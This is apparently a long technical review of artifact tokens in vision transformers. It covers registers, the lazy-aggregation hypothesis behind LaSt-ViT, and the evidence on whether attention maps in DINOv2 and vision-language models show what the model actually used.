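The best clue to the cause in "Vision Transformers Need Registers" comes from MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden pixels. The paper reports no artifacts in the output of a large MAE model and suggests that this is because MAE's loss applies only to individual patches. Nothing in that loss rewards a summary of the whole image, so training puts little pressure on the model to form one. MAE is an imperfect comparison, though, because its features are also much weaker. A linear probe on the large model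 reaches only about 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

The table compares the training losses of the five model families.

| Model | Loss on a summary of the image | Loss on individual patches | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | no | yes | none at Large size |
| DINO | yes | no | none |
| DINOv2 | yes | yes | in Large and bigger models |
| OpenCLIP | yes | no | yes, even at Base size |
| DeiT-III | yes | no | yes, even at Base size |

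Every model family with high-norm tokens is trained with a loss on a summary of the whole image. That loss alone can't be enough to produce them, because DINO is trained with one and has no high-norm tokens. DINO's size may be the reason, since Darcet and colleagues measured a base-size DINO, and DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at that size either. Adding a loss on individual patches doesn't prevent high-norm tokens, since DINOv2 is trained with one and still has them at larger sizes.

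### Lazy aggregation

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Cheng Shi, Yizhou Yu and Sibei Yang propose a more specific cause, a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. A label or caption describes what is in an image but not where it is, and most patches in a typical photograph are background. Because every patch can attend to every other, information about the object can spread into the background patches early in training, and the [CLS] token can then collect it from those patches.

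Suppose a dog covers 40 of an image's 196 patches. If the [CLS] token spreads its attention evenly over the patches, about 80% of the weight goes to the background. Once the background tokens also contain information about the dog, this even spread works well, and concentrating attention on the dog would lower the loss only slightly.

If this is right, registers shouldn't fix the problem, because they add a place for information about the image but change neither the loss nor the unrestricted attention.

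### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

To measure the shortcut, Shi and colleagues compare each patch token $x_p$ at the output with the image summary $q$, which is normally the [CLS] token. The Patch Score is their cosine similarity:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot q}{\|x_p\|\,\|q\|}.$$

For a convolutional network, which has no [CLS] token, $q$ is the average of the features at all locations. Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the labelled object's bounding box. The test uses ImageNet validation images with a single labelled object.

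| Training | Model | High-norm tokens | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ResNet | no | 68.4 |
| Labels | ViT | yes | 42.7 |
| Labels | ViT with registers | no | 41.5 |
| DINO | ResNet | no | 71.1 |
| DINO | ViT | no | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP | ResNet | no | 53.9 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT | yes | 39.8 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT with registers | no | 37.6 |

Registers remove the high norms in both cases but don't raise Point-in-Box. The DINO transformer never had high norms, yet it scores 26 points below a ResNet trained by the same method. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms aren't the root cause of the misplaced similarity, and this seems right.

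It's less clear how bad a score of about 40 is. A patch picked at random would land in the box at a rate equal to the box's average share of the image area. If background fills more than half of a typical image, as Shi and Yang wrote in an earlier draft, 42.7 could be close to chance. The top-scoring patch would then have little relation to the object, rather than reflecting a preference for background. But background patches dominate the highest scores in the full distribution, which suggests there is such a preference.

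The comparison with ResNets is also uneven. A ResNet's summary is the average of its own local features, so locations with strong features contribute most to the summary and tend to resemble it. A vision transformer's [CLS] token is a vector updated separately from the patches. A fairer comparison would use a transformer that also averages its patches.

The earlier draft also defines the Patch Score differently, as a plain dot product without dividing by the lengths, but reports exactly the same Point-in-Box scores. The difference matters for long tokens. Suppose the summary is $(3, 4)$, an object patch is $(4, 3)$ and a long background patch is $(0, 40)$. The object patch has the higher cosine with the summary (0.96 against 0.80), but the background patch has the higher dot product (160 against 24). One of the two formulas probably misdescribes the calculation, but anyone who wants to use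 the metric on models with high-norm tokens should check which one the code uses.

A patch may have a high cosine similarity with [CLS] without containing much information about the class, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate the cosine, as they did for registers. If the patch does contain that information, the Patch Score doesn't show whether it came from the object, as lazy aggregation requires, or from [CLS].

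### Testing the proposed causes

Shi and colleagues first masked input patches for a label-trained ViT-B/16 and classified the images again. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest Patch Scores, did not lower accuracy, and at some masking levels raised it by about a point. Masking 70% of the patches starting with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by about 60 points.

The masking experiment shows that the pixels under high-scoring patches contribute little to classification. If those patches still resemble the image summary, the resemblance must come from elsewhere in the image. But the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on these patches' tokens. Masking erases only the pixels, so the tokens stay in the sequence and can still collect information from the object. Testing for reliance would require blocking [CLS] from attending to these tokens inside the network.

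Shi and colleagues then tracked the Point-in-Box scores of a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 through training. The transformer scored 0.42 when its classification accuracy was 10% and 0.44 when it had reached 60%. The ResNet scored higher throughout. They take this as evidence that the shortcut develops at the very start of training.

A nearly flat curve could also mean that the model never learned to align patches with the summary, and so never learned the shortcut. Measuring an untrained network would help test this. If it also scored about 0.42, there would be no early learning to explain.

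Two more experiments changed the proposed causes directly. The first used a base-size model trained with 28 × 28 pixel patches instead of 16 × 16 ones, which reduced the share of background patches by about 10%. The second replaced global attention in a small model with attention limited to small windows.

| Change | Point-in-Box | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 28 pixels instead of 16 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 62% → 55% |
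| Windowed attention in layers 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 50.1 → 52.1 | 72.3% → 71.7% |
| Windowed attention in all layers | 50.1 → 59.8 | 72.3% → 63.9% |

The window results fit the hypothesis well, since information about an object can't easily reach distant background when attention is local. The patch-size result is weaker evidence because both models learn from the same image-level labels, although Shi and colleagues present it as a test of coarse supervision. Larger patches also cut the number of tokens from 196 to 64 and change which patches count as inside a box. Shi and Yang called the improvement unstable in their earlier draft. A more direct test would keep the patch size the same and add labels for each patch.

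These experiments all measure Point-in-Box and accuracy, but none measures token norms. They can support the claim that lazy aggregation causes misplaced similarity, but they can't show that it produces high-norm tokens.

### How LaSt-ViT works

The proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT (short for LazyStrike ViT), changes how the model forms its image summary. Instead of letting a [CLS] token gather information through attention, the model computes the summary from the final patch tokens:

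1. For each patch, treat the token's $D$ coordinates, or channels, as a sequence. Take its Fourier transform, reduce the high frequencies with Gaussian weights and transform back. The result is a smoothed token $\hat x$.
2. For each patch $i$ and channel $j$, compute a stability score, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:
$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}.$$
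3. In each channel, select the $K$ patches with the highest scores.
4. Average the original values of those patches to get that channel of the summary.

Different channels can select different patches. A patch's vote count is the number of channels that select it. Shi and colleagues found that patches with many votes mostly lie on the object.

Here is one channel with four patches and $K = 2$, ignoring $\varepsilon$.

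| Patch | Original value | Smoothed value | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.9 | −9.0 |

The model selects A and B, so this channel of the summary is 2.5. Patch D changes least under smoothing but ranks last because its smoothed value is negative. The score therefore favours positive values as well as stable ones, which makes the method partly similar to max pooling, where the summary takes the largest value in each channel.

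Shi and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that object patches vary less across channels than background patches do. This is hard to accept as a general property of vision transformers, because the order of their channels is arbitrary. For example, a filter that removes only the highest frequency leaves the token $(5, 5, 0, 0)$ unchanged. Swapping the second and third channels throughout the network doesn't change the function the network computes, but the token becomes $(5, 0, 5, 0)$, which the same filter turns into $(2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5)$. Training with the filter may well organize the channels so that smoothness becomes meaningful, but then the filter creates the property used to justify it.

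### What LaSt-ViT improves

The method raises scores for all three kinds of training. In the table, zero-shot segmentation means matching patch tokens to class names without further training. The detection score is average precision on object classes the detector was not trained on.

| Test | Encoder | Original | LaSt-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-Box | ViT trained on labels | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Point-in-Box | CLIP | 39.8 | 50.1 |
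| Point-in-Box | DINO | 44.5 | 69.7 |
| Zero-shot segmentation, VOC, mIoU | CLIP Base | 49.0 | 75.0 |
| Zero-shot segmentation, VOC, mIoU | CLIP Large | 17.1 | 72.4 |
| Zero-shot segmentation, ADE20k, mIoU | CLIP Base | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Detection of new classes, COCO | F-ViT Base | 17.5 | 33.3 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007, corloc | DINO Small | 61.9 (LOST) | 64.4 |

(DINO's original Point-in-Box score is 45.3 in one of the paper's tables and 44.5 in another.)

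The DINO result is close to the DINO-trained ResNet's 71.1. The label-trained model improves but remains 13 points below its ResNet counterpart. DINO's gains show that fixing misplaced similarity can help even a model that had no high-norm tokens.

LaSt-ViT's segmentation gains look very large partly because the baseline, unmodified CLIP output, is poor. Averaged over six benchmarks, CLIP Base rises from 14.3 to 22.6 mIoU. The MaskCLIP baseline in Chen and colleagues' tests averaged 32.21 on a different set of benchmarks, but the gap still suggests that LaSt-ViT should also be compared with stronger baselines.

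Unlike windowed attention, LaSt-ViT loses little or no classification accuracy. According to the earlier draft, the label-trained DeiT rose from 81.0% to 81.7% on ImageNet, while a linear probe on DINO fell from 77.0% to 76.4%. The main drawback is the training required. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on 640 million image-text samples and retrained the other models, so adopting LaSt-ViT takes no less training than adopting registers.

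An ablation that trained OpenCLIP with different ways of forming the summary gives a better idea of what causes the gains.

| Summary | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | COCO mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Maximum of each channel | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K = 1$ | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K = 98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| All 196 patches averaged | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

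Max pooling, which needs no Fourier transform, achieves 61 of LaSt-ViT's 65 points of improvement on VOC, whereas averaging all the patches achieves almost none. Most of the improvement evidently comes from taking each channel's value from selected patches. The stability score helps more on COCO, and choosing half the patches instead of one avoids max pooling's loss of accuracy.

These results are good evidence for part of the hypothesis, namely that the way a model forms its image summary during training strongly affects whether its patch tokens describe what is at their own location.

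### Are high norms a late stage of the same problem?

Shi and colleagues argue that high-norm tokens and misplaced similarity are linked. They report in an appendix that patches with higher norms typically have higher Patch Scores, and that LaSt-ViT removes both high-norm tokens and misplaced similarity. Misplaced similarity is present from the start of training in models of all sizes, whereas high norms appear only in the middle or late stages of training larger models. They therefore suggest that misplaced similarity builds up over time and leads to uneven gradient updates, which reinforce certain activations until a few tokens have very high norms.

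The order of events is consistent with the gradient mechanism, but the appendix doesn't test it. DINO has the bias but no high-norm tokens, so some other factor would be needed for the bias to produce them. Model size is an obvious candidate, although Bach and colleagues report high-norm tokens even in DeiT-III Small.

Removing both problems with one change doesn't show that one causes the other. In LaSt-ViT, the [CLS] token also no longer collects the image summary through attention, which could affect norms for reasons unrelated to background shortcuts. The ablation already includes a useful control, a model that averages all 196 patches. Its poor segmentation suggests that its patches are still misaligned. If its norm map were clean, high norms would depend on how the summary is formed, and perhaps not on lazy aggregation.

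Lazy aggregation is also hard to reconcile with how few tokens have high norms. It involves the whole background, often more than half of the patches, but only about 2% of tokens in the giant DINOv2 have high norms. Spreading information over many patches doesn't explain why six of them would have norms ten times as large as the rest. Attention sinks explain the small number better, because one or a few tokens are enough to absorb a head's unused attention.

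Jiang and colleagues' attention-bias experiment adds to this doubt, since OpenCLIP classified images just as well without high-norm tokens. The model might still store the image's meaning in ordinary background patches, but then high-norm tokens would be separate from that shortcut.

Restricting attention doesn't reliably prevent long tokens either, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found some, though of a different kind, in the window-based Swin.

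The explanation for DINO is the weakest. Shi and colleagues attribute its lack of high norms to the small crops in its training, which they think provide local supervision. DINOv2 also trains on small crops and adds a loss on individual patches, which should provide even more local supervision, yet it has the most prominent high-norm tokens of all. The self-supervised experiments with LaSt-ViT used the original DINO, so they don't address DINOv2. An earlier draft also suggested that large models are more affected because they tend to use 14-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones. But the released DINOv2 models all use 14-pixel patches, and only the bigger ones have high-norm tokens.

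Current evidence suggests that misplaced similarity and high norms are two problems that share some conditions, mainly a loss computed on an image summary and attention that can reach every patch. Registers solve the problem they were designed for, high norms on patch tokens, but they leave the shared conditions in place. This may be why high norms still appear in models with registers, though only on the registers themselves.

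No independent team seems to have tested lazy aggregation yet, but two experiments could help. Measuring Point-in-Box before and after adding a test-time register to a finished model would show how much of the misplaced similarity comes from the high-norm tokens. Training a large DINOv2 with LaSt-ViT's pooling would test whether lazy aggregation causes high norms. If it does, register neurons should never develop at any point in training.

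## Does a clean attention map show what the model used?

A clean attention map can highlight the right object without showing what the model used to produce its answer. Registers remove the bright spots from the map, and what remains often looks like an explanation, as when the map highlights a dog and the model answers "dog". In large DINOv2 models with registers, there is good evidence that what the map highlights differs from what the model used.

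### The assumption behind the map

In the last attention block, each head computes the [CLS] token's output as

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

This is a weighted average of value vectors. If each $v_i$ describes patch $i$, then $a_i$ seems to tell how much that patch counted. Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. It needs at least four things to be true:

- Each patch token still describes its own patch.
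- The value vectors have similar lengths, so that a larger weight means a larger contribution.
- Nearly all the weight falls on patches, because the map shows nothing else.
- Attention in this layer accounts for most of the final [CLS] token.

A high-norm token no longer represents the patch at its position. Suppose an image shows a dog beneath the sky, and 60% of the [CLS] token's attention goes to a sky patch whose token has lost the sky's content and now holds a summary of the image. The attention map highlights the sky, but the information the [CLS] token collects there may be about the dog. The 60% weight is correct, but showing it on the sky misleads readers about what the model used.

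When the high norms move into registers, the patch tokens keep the information about their patches. But attention also moves to the registers, which the attention map doesn't show.

### Attention that the map leaves out

With registers, the attention output has two parts, which Lappe and Giese write as

$$o_{[\mathrm{CLS}]} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}.$$

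The four released DINOv2 models with registers differ in how the last layer's [CLS] attention divides between patches and registers. In measurements on photographs from the MS COCO validation set, the Small and Base models attend mainly to patches, while Large and giant attend more to registers. The giant model also varies a great deal between images, attending mostly to patches for some and giving them almost no attention for others.

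The usual way of drawing a map hides this split, because it rescales the patch weights until the brightest patch has full brightness. Take an image with four patches, and compare a model that puts 0.8 of its attention on a register with one that has no register:

| Token | Weight with a register | Weight without a register | Brightness in both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 0.80 | – | not shown |
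| Patch A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Patch B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Patch C | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Patch D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The two maps are identical, although patch A gets five times as much attention in the second model.

But the register's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight of 0.8. If its value vector has length 0.1 and the patches' value vectors have length 1, the register adds a vector of length 0.08, less than patch A's 0.10. If all the value vectors have length 1, the register adds a vector of length 0.80, more than the four patches combined.

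### Cutting off the patches or the registers

Lappe and Giese measured how much patch tokens and register tokens each contribute to the output. They zeroed the last layer's attention to one kind of token, recomputed the output from the other kind alone, and compared each result with the full output.

Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the outputs arrange a set of images. Let each row of $X$ be the full output for one image and each row of $Y$ the reduced output, both with the mean over images subtracted. Then

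$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

The entries of $XX^\top$ are the dot products between every pair of images. A score of 1 means that images which are similar in one version are equally similar in the other, up to a common scale. If $p$ and $r$ are the patch and register parts, the similarity of images 1 and 2 in the full output is

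$$(p_1 + r_1)\cdot(p_2 + r_2) = p_1\cdot p_2 + r_1\cdot r_2 + p_1\cdot r_2 + r_1\cdot p_2.$$

An attention map over patches helps explain only $p_1 \cdot p_2$.

In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match got much worse as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The pattern was the same on ImageNet images.

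A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output for one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then tested it on patch-only outputs for other images. It did poorly with the two larger models, even when it only needed the correct class among its top five guesses.

One image shows how far the parts can diverge. The giant's map for it looks clean, but the patch part and the full output have a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so they are practically at right angles. A small patch part alone wouldn't produce this. If the output is $p + r$ and $p$ is at right angles to it, then

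$$p\cdot(p+r) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p\cdot r = -\|p\|^2.$$

The register part must therefore cancel the patch part along the patch part's direction. For example, if $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (-1, 5)$, the output $p + r$ is $(0, 5)$, which has no component along $p$. Lappe and Giese say that not every image shows so large a gap, so the CKA results are better evidence about the model as a whole.

### Do the registers supply the content?

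Lappe and Giese's experiment does not fully support their conclusion that global information in large models comes mainly from the registers. They compared the two parts without the skip connection, which adds the [CLS] token's previous value to the attention output. The comparison therefore covers only what the last attention block adds, and the final summary may depend very little on that addition.

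The classification test could also fail when the patch-only outputs still identify the class. If the registers always add roughly the same vector, removing them shifts every output by that vector, which could mislead a classifier trained on full outputs. Training a second classifier on the patch-only outputs would show whether they still identify the class.

CKA subtracts the mean, so a constant shift doesn't affect it. But the giant model's attention to registers varies between images, so even a register with the same value vector in every image would add more to some outputs than to others. CKA would include that variation in how the images are arranged relative to each other.

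The fixed-register test by Sun and colleagues gives a stronger reason for caution. The giant model classified images just as well with its registers held constant across images, although one register takes most of its last-layer [CLS] attention. In that test, any image information in the final [CLS] token must have come from patch tokens at some layer.

The intact model might still read image content from its registers and have a second route when they are constant. Repeating the CKA test with fixed registers would help distinguish these possibilities. If the register-only output still matched the full output in the giant model, the match couldn't depend on image content stored in the registers.

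Even so, the map is not a reliable guide to what the model used. If the registers supply content, the map omits an important source. If they supply a constant and the [CLS] token collected its information in earlier layers, the last layer's attention doesn't show where that information came from.

### A summary that is nearly finished before the last layer

Lappe and Giese found evidence for that second possibility in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Including the skip connection, the [CLS] token after attention is

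$$o_{[\mathrm{CLS}]} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}v_{[\mathrm{CLS}]} + o^{\text{prev}}_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}.$$

The last term, the skip connection, has no attention weight, so no attention map can show it. Lappe and Giese compared its length with that of the patch part. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the skip connection was far larger.

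They also compared the [CLS] token at each layer with its final state. In the smaller models, the similarity is low until the last layer and then jumps, so much of the change happens in that layer. In the giant model, the [CLS] token approaches its final state gradually and is already very close to it one layer before the end. A map of the last layer's attention therefore shows only where a small final correction came from.

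Length alone is a rough measure, because a few extreme coordinates can make a vector long and the next layer normalization can shrink them. But the CKA results were consistent with it. In the larger models, the patch part didn't reproduce the arrangement of images in the full output. The patch part in this experiment includes the high-norm patches, so the last layer's patches don't account for the giant model's summary even with the tokens that are so informative under a probe.

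Lappe and Giese think this disconnect arises because very large models have more capacity than the task needs and so finish the summary before the last layer. They recommend building future models without registers or a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and using a direct penalty to keep patch tokens ordinary. They didn't train such a model, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Their evidence covers only DINOv2, and they found no disconnect in its Small and Base versions, which matters because Base is widely used.

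### Tracing content through earlier layers

This argument concerns only the last layer. Registers start with no information about the image, so any they hold by the end came from patches, directly or through other tokens. A last-layer attention map could therefore happen to show the patches the model used, if the registers gathered their information from the same patches that the [CLS] token attends to in that layer.

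Suppose that the last layer puts 0.80 of its attention on a register, 0.05 on patch A and 0.15 on patch B. Assume for simplicity that all value vectors are equally long and that content just adds up. What the map is worth depends on where the register got its content:

| Register's content | Total from A | Total from B | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from A, 75% from B | 0.25 | 0.75 | correct |
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 0.77 | 0.23 | wrong way round |

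In both cases the map shows B three times as bright as A, but in the second case A contributed more than three times as much as B.

Tracing content through a real model is harder than this arithmetic. It would have to follow each patch's content through every layer, including the value vectors, the skip connections and the nonlinear MLPs. It would also have to account for content moving between patches, because after 23 or 39 layers a patch token holds much more than its own pixels. This is also true of models without registers.

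A trace would support the clean maps if it showed that the patches they highlight are also the ones whose content reached the summary, counting all routes. A mismatch across many images would count against the maps. Researchers would then need to confirm either result by changing the highlighted patches in the input and measuring how the output changes. Lappe and Giese did neither the trace nor this test, so they showed that the last-layer map is incomplete in large models, but not that it always highlights the wrong patches.

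### Scoring maps as object outlines

Researchers often judge attention maps by how well they outline objects. Jiang and colleagues did this on 4,276 ImageNet images with labelled outlines. They averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over heads, split each map into object and background, and compared the result with the labelled outline. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map's brightness ranks object pixels above background pixels.

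| Model | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

OpenCLIP gains 5.3 points of mIoU. Jiang and colleagues suspect it gains more than DINOv2 because its original maps have more artifacts. Trained registers lower DINOv2's mIoU by 4.4 points but raise its pixel accuracy by 3.8.

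Overlap and pixel accuracy can move in opposite directions when the mask shrinks. In an image of 100 pixels with 20 on the object, a mask with 18 object pixels and 20 background pixels has an overlap of 18/40, or 45%, and labels 78 pixels correctly. A mask with only 6 object pixels and no background has a lower overlap (6/20, or 30%) but labels 86 pixels correctly. Trained registers may have a similar effect, though the small drop in mAP suggests that the cutoff doesn't fully explain the change in scores.

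The result for trained registers is striking because the same model scores much better than the original on LOST, which compares patch features instead of using [CLS] attention. Cleaner patch features evidently don't guarantee a better mask. One possible reason is that in a Large model with registers, patches receive only the attention left over from the registers.

An attention map can match the object in an image without showing what the model used to recognize it. Suppose a model recognizes boats mainly by the water around them. A map that highlighted the boat would get a good segmentation score but mislead the reader, and a faithful map would score badly because it highlighted the water. Segmentation scores measure how cleanly a map covers the object, which is useful if someone wants a mask, but they don't test whether the map explains what the model did.

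### Cleaner maps, same answers

In vision-language models, the same problem also arises in a second network, the language model. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, and the language model reads them together with a question. The map usually shows the language model's attention from the question or the answer to the image tokens.

Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, using 100 register neurons out of about 100,000, and didn't pass the register on to the language model. Without the register, the encoder's high-norm tokens also showed up as bright spots in the language model's attention. Adding the register removed those spots. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had picked the wrong person as the "man closest to us".

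The average score on eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after. Individual scores changed by −0.5 to +0.8 points. The map changed visibly while the answers stayed about as good, which suggests that the bright spots had little to do with these answers.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger role for high-norm tokens. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the three to five encoder tokens per image with norms above 100 received about seven times as much attention as the rest. When the team fed image tokens through the language model in isolation, high-norm tokens produced words for the main object, such as "cat", far more often than other tokens did. Using only high-norm tokens gave strong results on questions about the whole scene, but leaving them out improved results on questions about details.

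This doesn't contradict the unchanged benchmark average, because a language model that can use high-norm tokens on their own may not need them when it also has the other image tokens.

Encoder tokens may not cause the bright spots in every vision-language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's high-norm tokens and develops its own visual sinks. The spots may come from the encoder in some models and from the language model in others, and cleaning the encoder can remove only the first kind.

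### Visual sinks made by the language model

The most detailed evidence on the second kind of spot comes from Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They studied ten vision-language models on questions about small objects in large images, where a labelled box marks the object in question. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside that box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token.

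Two of the models, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, share an image encoder but have different language models. Visual sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, so the language model must strongly affect how much attention the sinks receive.

Zhang and colleagues found that, after they subtracted the average image key, the sinks' keys aligned with the key of the language model's own text sink in every model with strong sinks. The median cosine similarity was at least 0.95 in four of these models and between 0.56 and 0.87 in the other three, which belong to the Gemma-4 family. An image token with such a key attracts queries for the same reason the text sink does. To remove the sinks, they shifted each sink's key along the direction of the text sink's key to the median of the image keys, and left the queries and values unchanged.

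The table shows the effect in the four models that had strong sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt.

| Model | Brightest image token lies on the object | Question's attention on the text sink |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% |

Accuracy changed by at most three points. The attention freed by the edit went back to the text sink, and the object received no more attention than before. It became the brightest spot on the map only because the edit had removed the brighter ones. When Zhang and colleagues instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still didn't improve.

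The sinks mattered so little because their value vectors added little to the attention output. Visual sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length.

The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the output of their layers. Shifting their keys hardly cleaned the map but noticeably changed the model's predictions. The brightness of background spots in an attention map therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on them.

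Zhang and colleagues also used the cleaned maps during reasoning. When a model became uncertain, they cropped the region with the most attention from the original image and gave it to the model as a second picture. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 with cleaned ones. This is better evidence for a map than a segmentation score because it shows that the highlighted region helps the model answer, but it doesn't show that the model had relied on that region for its first answer.

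In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) found that such spots can also move without much effect on the answer. Ten of the 25 vision-language models they studied develop massive activations on image tokens inside the language model, and in nine of the ten these tokens nearly always become attention sinks. In three Qwen3-VL models, common changes to the image, such as noise or extra brightness, moved the massive activation to a different token in at least 85% of the cases where it was present both before and after the change. Yet across the ten models, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 73.5% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the model and the change.

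### Weight is not contribution

Vision and language models share this problem because they use the same attention formula. A token adds $a_i v_i$ to the output, but the map shows only $a_i$. Su and colleagues treat this mismatch between attention and contribution as the essential property of a sink. In a language model, few people would take heavy attention to the first word of a text as a sign that the word is important. They are more tempted to interpret a bright spot in an image, because it has a location and they can usually find something there.

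Several checks can show whether a particular attention map is trustworthy. The easiest is to plot a map of token norms next to it. The norms should be those of the tokens entering the layer whose attention is shown, because norms drop in the last layer of DINOv2 Large. If a bright patch has a very high norm, its location probably means little. Some attention sinks have ordinary norms, so an ordinary norm doesn't show that the location is meaningful.

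What an attention map shows also depends on which queries it includes. Swin and PVT have no [CLS] token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues average the attention that each token receives from all the others. This average shows which tokens receive the most attention across the image, but it doesn't show which tokens contribute to a summary of the image.

Another simple check is to report the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the map, which are the registers, the [CLS] token itself and, in a vision-language model, the text. A fixed brightness scale for all images would keep a patch with 10% of the attention from looking like one with 50%. In a model like the giant DINOv2, the share outside the map varies so much from image to image that it has to accompany each one.

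Scaling the weights by the value vectors brings the map closer to what each token adds. With several heads, the contribution of token $i$ has length

$$c_i = \Big\|\sum_h a_i^h\, W_O^h\, v_i^h\Big\|,$$

where $W_O^h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$. This removes sinks with short value vectors, but it would still highlight one that adds the same long vector to every image. For a register, subtracting its average contribution over many images leaves the part that depends on the image. The skip connection belongs in the comparison too, because even a complete account of the attention output may describe only a small correction.

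In a vision-language model, you can also test an attention map by changing the question. *SAGE* (2026) compares one model's maps for three different prompts. The early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions for all three, while the middle layers' maps change with the prompt. A region that stays highlighted when the question changes is a poor explanation of any particular answer.

Another check is to use gradients, which measure how much a small change to a token would change the output. *DEX-AR* (2026) reports that bright background tokens had high attention but a negligible gradient for the predicted word, such as "cat" or "horse", and concludes that these tokens don't drive the choice of word. That is plausible, but a gradient covers only small changes. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues switched off its register neurons without providing another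 sink, so a token can matter a lot as a sink even if its exact content doesn't.

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a model relies on a token, but the result depends on what replaces the token. Zeros are a poor choice because an all-zero token never occurs in normal use. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compares four replacements for registers in Small and Base models: zeros, averages over many images, random noise with matching statistics, and registers from other images. Zeros made the attention patterns diverge increasingly from the original, while averages preserved them. As with massive activations in language models, a model that fails with zeros but works with averages depends on the token being present, but not on its image-specific content.

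To test a patch, one can change either its pixels or its token. Covering the patch in the input tests whether the model depends on the image content there, while replacing its token in a late layer tests whether the model depends on the information the token holds by then. In a high-norm token, that information differs from the patch's content. It is also safer to replace all the high-norm tokens together, because Lu and colleagues found in CLIP that when they hid one, another patch took its place. The effect should then be compared with that of replacing the same number of ordinary patch tokens.
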